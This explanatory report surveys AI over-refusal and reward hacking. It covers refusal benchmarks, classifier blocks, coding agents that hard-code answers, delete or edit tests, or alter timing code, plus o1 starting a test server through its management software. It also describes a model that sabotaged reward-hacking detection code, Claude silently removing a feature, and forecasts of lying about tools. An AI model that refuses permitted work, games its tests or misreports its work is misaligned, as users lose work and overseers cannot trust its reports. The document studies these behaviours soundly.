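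Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If each harmless request has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrongly blocked, an agent that makes 100 of them in one job has about a 39% chance of at least one wrong block. In practice wrong blocks cluster by subject, so a virologist meets them far more often than a web designer, who may never see one.

### Anthropic and Meta noticed first

The DeepMind team's 2021 list had already described a chatbot that avoided topics associated with hate speech. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Anthropic reported a broader version of the problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues). Many of Anthropic's early models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or other professional help when a user expressed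 any displeasure. The team wrote that this greatly limited the models' usefulness.

Anthropic explained the cause more fully in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues). The paper came out about two weeks after ChatGPT but described work on Anthropic's earlier models. The crowdworkers who rated replies had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. After one objectionable question, a model could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. To fix this, Anthropic had a model judge replies against written principles and trained the assistant to explain its objections instead of dodging the question. Too much of this training made the assistant add stock phrases of reassurance to its answers.

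Meta measured over-refusal before it released Llama 2 in July 2023. In its paper on the model, Meta reported that the version with the most safety training wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary helpful requests and 27% of 210 borderline prompts, which were harmless but contained sensitive words. One harmless request it refused was for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of toffee.

Users soon found their own examples and complained. On 7 August, less than three weeks after releasing Llama 2, Meta recommended removing the model's default system prompt, which contained broad instructions to be safe. Meta had known about false refusals beforehand, but it changed the default only after users complained, and said it was responding to feedback.

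Röttger and colleagues published XSTest the same month. They wrote 250 safe questions of ten types, including words with two meanings, figurative language, and questions about the privacy of fictional characters. They added 200 unsafe questions because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions. Without that prompt it refused 14%, so much of the over-refusal came from the system prompt, which anyone could delete.

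Anthropic's users had similar complaints about Claude 2.1, released that November, which became known for refusing to help kill Python processes. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it admitted that earlier models had often refused unnecessarily. It reported that needless refusals on XSTest had fallen from about 35% with Claude 2.1 to 9% with Claude 3 Opus, and it also checked for them using WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

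In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini image generator from making pictures of people after problems with the tool. Google gave two causes, one of which was that the model had become much more cautious than intended and had refused some harmless prompts entirely because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. Google's explanation did not include how often this had happened.

Cui and colleagues then automated the writing of test questions. They had one language model write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones that still looked suspicious, then had other models check the results, which produced about 80,000 prompts. A harder subset contains more than 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused, so a high refusal rate on it doesn't mean that a model refuses many ordinary requests. Among the models they tested, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse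 more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9, which suggests that developers had largely made models safer by making them refuse more of both.

### Scores in August 2026

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran these and other tests on six models. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused. The last column covers StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, so a high refusal rate there is desirable.

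| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard set | FalseReject | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, model only | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, including classifier blocks | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 97.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

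These models refuse so few of XSTest's questions that it no longer shows differences between them. FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals, still does.

The two rows for Opus 5 show that testing a model without its filters can be misleading. Opus 5 looks like one of the least restrictive models until the classifier's blocks are included. Over all 7,664 prompts in the study, the classifier stopped 794 requests and the model itself refused 790. Of the requests the classifier stopped, 517 came from sets labelled harmless.

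Gemini 3 Flash is an encouraging exception to the old trade-off, refusing nearly 95% of the harmful requests but only 7% of the hard harmless ones. These tests use plain requests, so they don't measure whether it would resist a determined attacker.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. A common shortcut is to search for phrases that usually begin a refusal. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal and then answered, so this method counted 32.8% of its replies to all the prompts as refusals, while two other models that read the replies agreed that only 20.9% were. Opus 5 declined in a more conversational way, so the search missed some of its refusals, counting 7.0% compared with the two models' 11.5%.

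### Safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a different kind of safety training with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that earlier ChatGPT models had learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. This works for openly malicious requests but works badly for dual-use ones, where the answer has both harmless and harmful uses. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. That person may be planning a display for a public holiday, doing a school project or building explosives.

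The new training assesses the answer rather than the user's presumed motives. Its reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so an answer has to do reasonably well on both. To use invented scores, a full technical answer to the firework question might get 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might get 0.1 and 1, which also gives 0.1. A general explanation that refers the user to the manufacturer's instructions might get 0.6 and 1, for a higher reward of 0.6. Training with this reward therefore encourages the model to look for a partial answer.

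This makes refusal tests harder to interpret. Jordan's judges counted watered-down answers in a separate category, which the percentages in the table leave out. A model could therefore lower its refusal rate by giving vague replies that are no more useful to a chemistry teacher than a refusal.

### Blocked biology and security work

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a prototype classifier that resisted attacks well would have refused 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, close to the 0.5% in the example above.

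Anthropic deliberately accepted more wrong blocks when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Classifiers sent most biology and chemistry requests, as well as requests related to cybersecurity, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The company said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average is a poor measure of the effect on specialists whose daily work fell in the blocked areas.

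Security researchers complained within days. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who said that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post" if they had some link to security. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking it to write secure code set off the safeguards.

Rob Patro, who maintains a widely used program for measuring gene activity, asked Fable 5 to help rewrite it in another programming language. Patro (2026) recounts in *Fable is not a useful model* that the system immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Older Claude models had helped him with several similar rewrites. The task was ordinary programming, but its description presumably contained many genetics terms, so the classifier may have made much the same mistake as Llama 2 did with "Christmas crack".

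Anthropic had reported very low rates of over-refusal for the model itself in the areas it tested. That finding is consistent with all these complaints, because the blocks came from the classifiers rather than the model.

In August the company loosened the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Staff rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, these changes cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%.

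Even after an 85% cut in blocks, most of those that remain can be wrong. In the earlier example, the filter blocked about 5,100 of a million requests, so an 85% cut would leave about 765. If 99 of those were still correct, there would be almost seven wrong blocks for each correct one. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research but published no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the change reduced safety.

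Fable 5 still could not be used for professional drug development, because the classifier was designed to cover virology, toxicology and molecular design. Some everyday questions also seem to have remained blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an observer's joke that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made, and reports that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

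### Refusals that users cannot see

Complaints can reveal over-refusal only if users know they have been turned down. Users could see when Fable 5 sent their biology questions to another model. But at launch, hidden limits also made its answers to requests about developing frontier language models less effective. Anthropic expected these limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company apologised and made the limits visible, according to Fortune (2026), and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined them.

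Someone who receives a deliberately weakened answer may conclude that the model is bad at the task. Even a visible switch to another model can mislead testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a more puzzling complaint from November 2026, when users accused Claude of undermining their work. The founder of a dating company said Claude had agreed to build a racial filter, then removed it without reporting the change. Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage work. A spokesperson said some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task.

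Many people would not call a racial filter harmless, so this is a poor example of over-refusal. But the same behaviour could affect harmless work, and none of the standard tests would catch it, because they consist of single questions. Of all the forms of over-refusal, this one most plausibly needed long, real tasks to expose it. However, Anthropic already had a name for it, so its staff may well have seen it before the complaints.

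### What only real requests could show

Developers could discover ordinary over-refusal without releasing a model to the public. Anthropic found it with paid crowdworkers, and Meta measured it with 210 prompts. XSTest only required people to think of 250 innocent questions that sound bad. The main effect of the complaints about Llama 2 and Claude 2.1 was that developers quickly began treating a known fault as urgent.

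But those tests could not show how much over-refusal would cost, because that depends on what people ask. Meta had a false refusal rate of 0.05% for ordinary requests and 27% for borderline ones. The overall rate depends on how often real users make borderline requests:

| Share of harmless requests that are borderline | Overall false refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 1.4% |
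| 20% | 5.4% |

A company that assumed 0.1% would think the problem trivial, but the bottom row might apply to a hospital or a security firm. Writing more borderline test questions does not show which row applies.

A developer can get this information from records of an earlier model's use, as Anthropic did when it measured its 2025 classifiers against Claude.ai traffic. It therefore needs some real use, but it doesn't have to test each new filter on the public. The records become less representative, though, because people stop asking for things that a model refuses. If biologists give up on Fable 5 after a week of blocked questions, the next month's records will contain fewer biology questions, and the classifier will seem to cause less trouble than it does.

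## Reward hacking by coding agents: who saw it first?

Developers needed records of real requests to find out how much harm over-refusal did, but their own training records held evidence of reward hacking by coding agents. A model learns to exploit a score during training, when a program grades its work and the developer keeps the records, so the developer should see the problem before any customer does. This mostly happened in early 2025, though one company learned about its agent's reward hacking from strangers on the internet.

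### When a score can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. The true reward measures what the developer wants, and the proxy is the score that the developer actually uses. The pair is hackable if some change of behaviour raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. In symbols, there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, such that

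*J*proxy(π) < *J*proxy(π′) and *J*true(π) > *J*true(π′)

where *J* is the average total reward that a way of behaving earns.

Suppose a developer wants a program that counts the days between two dates, and scores each attempt on five tests that the model can read. These numbers are invented:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Correct on other dates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt with a leap-year mistake | 4 of 5 | 97% |
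| Five stored answers and nothing else | 5 of 5 | 0% |
| Honest and correct | 5 of 5 | 100% |

Replacing the first program with the second raises the proxy from 80% to 100% but makes the program useless, so the score is hackable. The second program just stores the answers, which programmers call special-casing. A correct program would also score 100%, so training doesn't favor it over the fake. If the problem is hard, the model will probably find special-casing first, and training will then reinforce it.

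Hidden tests would stop this hack. If the developer adds ten hidden tests on ordinary dates, the stored answers pass only 5 of 15 tests, while the honest program with the mistake passes about 14. But a model could still find another way to cheat, such as writing a program that ends the test run before any test can fail.

Even a score that ranks programs correctly can be hackable. Suppose three programs are worth 1, 0.6 and 0 to the user, and they score 1, 0.5 and 0 on the tests. An agent that writes the best program 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time averages 0.55 on the tests, which beats the middle program's 0.5, but its average worth to the user is also 0.55, which is less than the middle program's 0.6. More generally, Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can mix behaviours in any proportion, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks every mixture exactly as the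 true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant across behaviours.

The proof shows only that a harmful way to raise the score exists, and training may never find it. With a finite list of behaviours, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe, but if it is rewarded only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both of the other rooms.

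### Warnings from before coding agents

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues listed reward hacking as one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They pointed out that a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. Amodei now runs Anthropic, and John Schulman, another co-author, was at OpenAI, so both companies must have heard of the problem.

In December 2016 OpenAI described the boat race that the 2021 research programme later used as an example. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets for points as they reappeared, and scored on average about 20% more than human players.

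By 2020, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had collected about 60 such cases, which they called "specification gaming". In one, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but the resulting circuit picked up signals from nearby computers instead.

The case closest to today's coding agents involved GenProg, a program from around 2010 that repaired software by trying random edits and keeping those that passed the tests. One test compared the repaired program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg deleted the file and made the program output nothing, so the two matched. When repairing a sorting program, it made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted.

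A tester could have built a test for coding agents from the GenProg story alone. Early researchers also studied the problem experimentally. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote flawed scores for nine settings, and that training produced reward hacking in five of them. In some experiments the true reward at first rose with the flawed score and then suddenly collapsed, so good early results did not guarantee good later ones.

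The early cases did not show whether language models would cheat too, or how often. Unlike GenProg, a language model can read a programmer's instructions and explain them back, so someone could reasonably have hoped in 2022 that a model able to understand "fix the bug" would not delete the test.

### The order of events in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI described an early case in September 2024, in its system card for the reasoning model o1. In a computer security test, the server that the model was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model gained access to the software that managed the test, then started the server with a command that printed the answer. OpenAI saw this before releasing the model.

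The exception came in February 2025, when Sakana AI, a Japanese company, said its agent had rewritten code for Nvidia's chips and made some of it 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders ran the published code and found that some of it was slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that its agent had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid some correctness checks. The public saw this problem first, but any independent reviewer could have tested the code in the same way before the announcement.

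A few days later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* said that the model occasionally special-cased tests in coding tools such as Claude Code, usually by returning the expected values directly and sometimes by changing the tests. This tended to happen after several honest attempts had failed, or when the tests contradicted one another. Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking in training, and said that a system prompt asking for general solutions could reduce it.

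According to the card, user testing missed the behaviour "because it occurs infrequently in normal usage". Anthropic's own evaluations had found it. Defenders of iterative deployment would predict nearly the opposite, although far fewer people test a model before launch than use it afterwards. Anthropic made only partial fixes before launch, so it knowingly released a model with the fault.

On 10 March OpenAI published an account of hacks it had seen while training an unnamed reasoning model. Two had become systemic. In one, the model's code quit early in a way that the test software counted as a pass. In the other, the code raised a signal that made the software skip the tests. OpenAI found both by having a second model read the first one's written reasoning, and it then fixed the flaws. The account covers only training, so it doesn't show how often a released model would do the same to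 a customer.

Customers were also complaining. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant faced failing tests and "just casually deleted my test file". Complaints like this don't show how often the problem occurs, but they describe a harm to users that a training log cannot show, in this case losing tests the developer relied on and having to notice that they were gone.

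Many users seem not to have known that the developer had already described the fault. In May 2025, members of a forum for Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, discussed the system card for Anthropic's next models (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2025). One member quoted the card's explanation of hard-coded tests and added that experienced users keep telling newcomers to read these cards.

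METR tested OpenAI's o3 for about three weeks before its release in April 2025 and found reward hacking in 1% to 2% of the model's attempts at tasks. In June it published a fuller account of cheating by several recent models. One example, which Zhong and colleagues also cite, came from a set of AI research tasks in which speed counted. The model altered the function that reports the time, so the scoring program recorded a faster run than had taken place. METR is independent of OpenAI, but it needed only early access to the model to find the reward hacking.

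Anthropic and OpenAI therefore knew about reward hacking in their own models before customers complained about it. OpenAI also had an outside estimate of how often o3 did it.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Reward hacking is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because a model can pass the tests either by solving the problem or by cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini got round this by taking tasks from two established coding benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written instructions, which made it impossible to pass honestly. One altered test, for instance, required a function to report that 7 is not a prime number. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so any pass meant the model had cheated.

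A language model wrote the contradictory tests. The one-off version changed a single expected answer, while the conflicting version kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. For the harder benchmark, which uses real software projects with many files, the team discarded any test that the original correct solution could still pass.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks in the harder benchmark. In the simpler benchmark, where each task fits in a single file, it cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

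Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, such as redefining "equals" so that every comparison returned true, or counting how often a test called the function and changing the answer on the second call.

Developers and their customers can do a good deal about this without retraining the model:

| Model | Tasks | Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
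|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Simpler | Strict instructions instead of loose ones | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | Harder | Strict instructions instead of loose ones | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Harder | Strict instructions instead of loose ones | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | Harder | Option to stop and ask for a person | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | Harder | Option to stop and ask for a person | 49% | 12% |

All the rows use conflicting tests. Strict wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on small tasks but reduced it much less on large ones. Giving the models a way out reduced cheating far more in the two OpenAI models than in Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing but also made the models worse at honest work. Letting the models read but not edit the tests avoided most of that loss.

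GPT-5 could cheat on 54% of this benchmark's tasks and still cheat on a much smaller share of its customers' tasks. If one real task in a hundred had contradictory tests, and the model cheated on half of those, customers would see cheating in 0.5% of tasks. The true figure would be higher, because models also cheat when a task is merely difficult. Even so, this helps explain how the model could look alarming on the benchmark while most of its users noticed nothing.

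*ImpossibleBench* did not depend on customer use. The researchers could have built it from exploits already seen in GenProg as soon as models could edit files, and OpenAI or Anthropic could have run it on any unreleased model. Cheating is harder to detect by reading ordinary records. When Zhong and colleagues asked language models to spot it, the models caught 86–89% of cases on the simpler tasks but only 42–65% on the harder ones.

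### From faked tests to other misbehaviour

A faked test is a nuisance to a programmer, but it could also be a sign of a worse problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to those tricks.

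The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on some longer tasks that required tools.

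The most effective remedy was simply to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. One explanation is that a model which cheats against instructions comes to treat itself as a system that breaks rules, and that permission prevents this.

The experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to worse behaviour, but not how often this happens in normal training, because the team supplied the tricks and picked tasks where those tricks would work. It also gave developers a safety reason to care about faked tests, even if one had never wasted a customer's time.

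### Models that side with their grader

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which is a kind of behaviour, from reward-seeking, which is a reason for behaving. The boat hacked its reward without any concept of what a reward was. A coding model might seek reward without hacking it if it noticed that it could fake the tests but wrote an honest program because it judged that the grader would probably catch the fake.

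Ordinary use could not distinguish the second model from a trustworthy one, because both write a good program. To tell them apart, researchers have to create a situation in which what the grader rewards differs from what the developer wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in training, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The researchers instilled these beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise a statement in the prompt as a test.

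Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was clearly acting on its beliefs about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless style choices, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. As training went on, the model increasingly favored the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. Its choices changed comparatively little when neither party was a grader.

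They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average in the ordinary model, and by 86 in a version that others had trained to hack rewards.

These o3 versions were not the product that OpenAI released, and the result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, so both results could be right, but nobody has yet shown how much reinforcement learning it takes to produce the effect.

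### How an unrewarded habit spreads

A developer does not have to reward a habit for training to spread it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes under natural selection. In its simplest form, for one round of training,

change in the average level of a trait = Cov(*w*, *s*)

Here *s* is the level of the trait in each response, and *w* is the factor by which training multiplies that response's probability. The covariance is positive when responses with the trait tend to gain probability.

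In an invented example, a model thinks about the grader in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts pass the tests 60% of the time, and the others pass 40% of the time. Each round of training keeps the attempts that pass and discards the rest. Out of 100 attempts, 12 with the habit pass and 32 without it pass, so the habit's share rises to 12/44, or 27%. If the pass rates stay the same, the odds of the habit grow by half in every round, and after five rounds it appears in about 65% of attempts, even though the tests never checked for it.

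The researchers first tried this on a simple artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They built in a trait that the reward ignored, and it spread when it was positively correlated with good actions and declined when the correlation was negative. They then applied the equation to small language models.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a related framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It divides the change in a trait into the separate pressures that cause it. They predict that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training tasks favour strategies that help on every task, such as working out what the grader wants, over tricks that work on only one test. *Physics of RL* reached the same hypothesis with a toy mathematical model. The hypothesis is awkward for developers because adding more kinds of task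 is otherwise a sensible way to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks.

Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. Some of the model's training tasks accidentally rewarded it for guessing passwords and other credentials. Anthropic found that related hacks then appeared in tasks outside the training set. It checked every task of that kind and removed the faulty ones, but only from later training runs.

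### Rates in 2026

Recent models still cheat on impossible tasks, though less than their predecessors. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

| Impossible task | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Nothing about hacking | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
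| Using a computer's screen | Told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The instruction seems to have made Opus 4.6 slightly worse at the screen tasks, though this may be chance. All the coding figures are multiples of 2.5%, so each could be based on as few as 40 attempts. In that case, the gap between 45.0% and 37.5% would be three attempts, too few to show that one model is better.

Both models are now out of date. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in its training tasks at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. It was also much less likely than Claude Opus 5 to use leaked answers without telling the user. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which covers Mythos 5.1's successor, has separate sections on hacking during training and on impossible tasks, so Anthropic was still checking for both in November.

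### Would developers have acted without customers?

Researchers had predicted this class of failure on theoretical grounds by 2016, and a version of it had appeared in software even earlier, with GenProg. In 2025, developers found it in their own training runs and evaluations. Customers therefore did not discover the problem, but they may have made developers take it more seriously.

The best evidence of customers' influence is how Anthropic's approach changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet knowing that it sometimes faked tests. Three months later it released Claude 4, added reward hacking to the safety evaluations in its system card, and reported about two-thirds less hard-coding than in the earlier model. It also advertised the improvement in its launch announcement, which a company would be unlikely to do unless customers cared. Anthropic later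 had to correct its published figures for one test, a set of impossible tasks in Claude Code.

Still, I would expect developers to have acted on this fault without customers, if perhaps more slowly.

Flattery had raised the approval ratings that OpenAI was using to judge GPT-4o, so by its own measurements the company had reason not to fix it. Faked tests, by contrast, harm the developer directly by wasting expensive training on useless programs and making benchmark scores meaningless. OpenAI fixed the two flaws in its training software without customers having to ask, because the flaws were spoiling the training.

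AI companies also employ many programmers, who use these agents every day. If a model faked a test in one coding session in 500, and 1,000 employees each ran ten sessions a day, they would encounter about 20 cases daily. Some of them would be angry enough to tell the people who trained the model. Within a few weeks, Anthropic would probably have seen most of what its customers later complained about.

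Employees' experience with coding agents is a poor guide to how reward hacking affects the many customers who now build software without being able to read code. Employees can read it, and they work next to people who can explain what went wrong. If an agent hard-codes the answers that the tests expect and reports that all the tests pass, a customer who cannot read the code has no reason to complain until the program gives a wrong answer that matters, and even then may not connect it with the agent. Public release exposes these customers to the fault without making it much easier for the developer to see. The same is true of subtler hacks, such as GPT-5.1's tendency to use a web browser as a calculator. To find out how often this happens, a developer has to check finished work that looks successful, whether it comes from customers or from its own staff.

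## Can replayed conversations reveal problems before release?

GPT-5.1 reached ChatGPT's users in November 2025 with a habit of using a web browser as a calculator. OpenAI now thinks it could have caught the habit earlier by having GPT-5.1 respond to conversations that people had already had with the previous model, a method it calls deployment simulation. If the method works well, a developer can learn from real use without exposing anyone to the new model, which greatly weakens one of the main arguments for public release.

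### How a replay works

OpenAI described the method in June 2026, and Williams and colleagues set out the procedure in their study:

1. Staff draw a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in use, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. They discard the old model's reply to that message.
3. The unreleased model reads the conversation so far and writes a new reply.
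4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
5. Another model grades the replies for each kind of misbehaviour on the list, including any that the audit has added. The share it flags is the forecast.
6. After the release, staff run the same grading on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The new model writes only one reply in each replayed conversation. If a user asked three questions about a tax return, for example, the new model might answer the third, after its predecessor's answers to the first two. The replay doesn't show what the user would have said next. In early experiments, replaying several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

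The last step makes the method unusually easy to check because, unlike an ordinary safety test, it produces a forecast about real use. If the forecast is 16 bad replies per 100,000, the actual rate after release can show that it was wrong.

### The forecasts for GPT-5 models

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, recorded between August 2025 and March 2026, and made forecasts for the last three models. The 20 categories included harassment and lying about the results of a web search. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business customers, OpenAI staff, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to ordinary chat.

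The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts in advance. After the release, it improved the software and filed new forecasts on 20 April 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Both sets of GPT-5.4 forecasts were therefore blind, but only the first came before the release.

In OpenAI's most prominent result, replay correctly predicted whether the real rate of some kind of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The company's older tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7 of 13. Three of their six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the tests predicted no change. Without those three comparisons, replay's lead shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

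In the other 14 comparisons, where the rates changed less, replay was right 8 times and the older tests 9 times. A mistake about a small change matters less, but a developer doesn't know before the release which changes will be small.

Williams and colleagues also compared replay with a simpler method, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. They had predicted that replay would be more accurate overall, but the results did not support this. Replay came closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

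Across all three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. Any sensible guess would also correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming no change.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies:

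| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

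The first row is the best evidence for the method, because lying about tools more than tripled and replay predicted the new rate almost exactly. In each of the last three rows, replay predicted a fall but the rate rose. The actual rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast.

OpenAI had already tried the method on this launch. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) cited the first forecasts as a further sign that the release was unlikely to bring very significant increases in misbehaviour. Encouragement of emotional reliance then rose by a factor of 2.5 and calculator hacking by a factor of 3. Both remained rare, at about one reply in 3,000, but even the improved April forecasts predicted that both would fall.

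To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. Because these were the right conversations, any remaining gap had to come from differences between the replay software and ChatGPT. These differences caused most of the largest errors. The team calculated that with a perfect copy of ChatGPT's set-up, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. It has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause. This is encouraging for the method because software is easier to change than users' habits, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix worked.

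### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had a browser tool for searching the web, but it sometimes used the tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Someone who asked for a percentage might get the right number but a false impression of where it came from.

OpenAI classes this behaviour as reward hacking, so GPT-5.1's training presumably rewarded it for appearing to search. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the model had learned to invoke search superficially. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI listed the behaviour as using the calculator to avoid citations. That label suggests the model may have used the calculator because a sum leaves it with no web page to cite.

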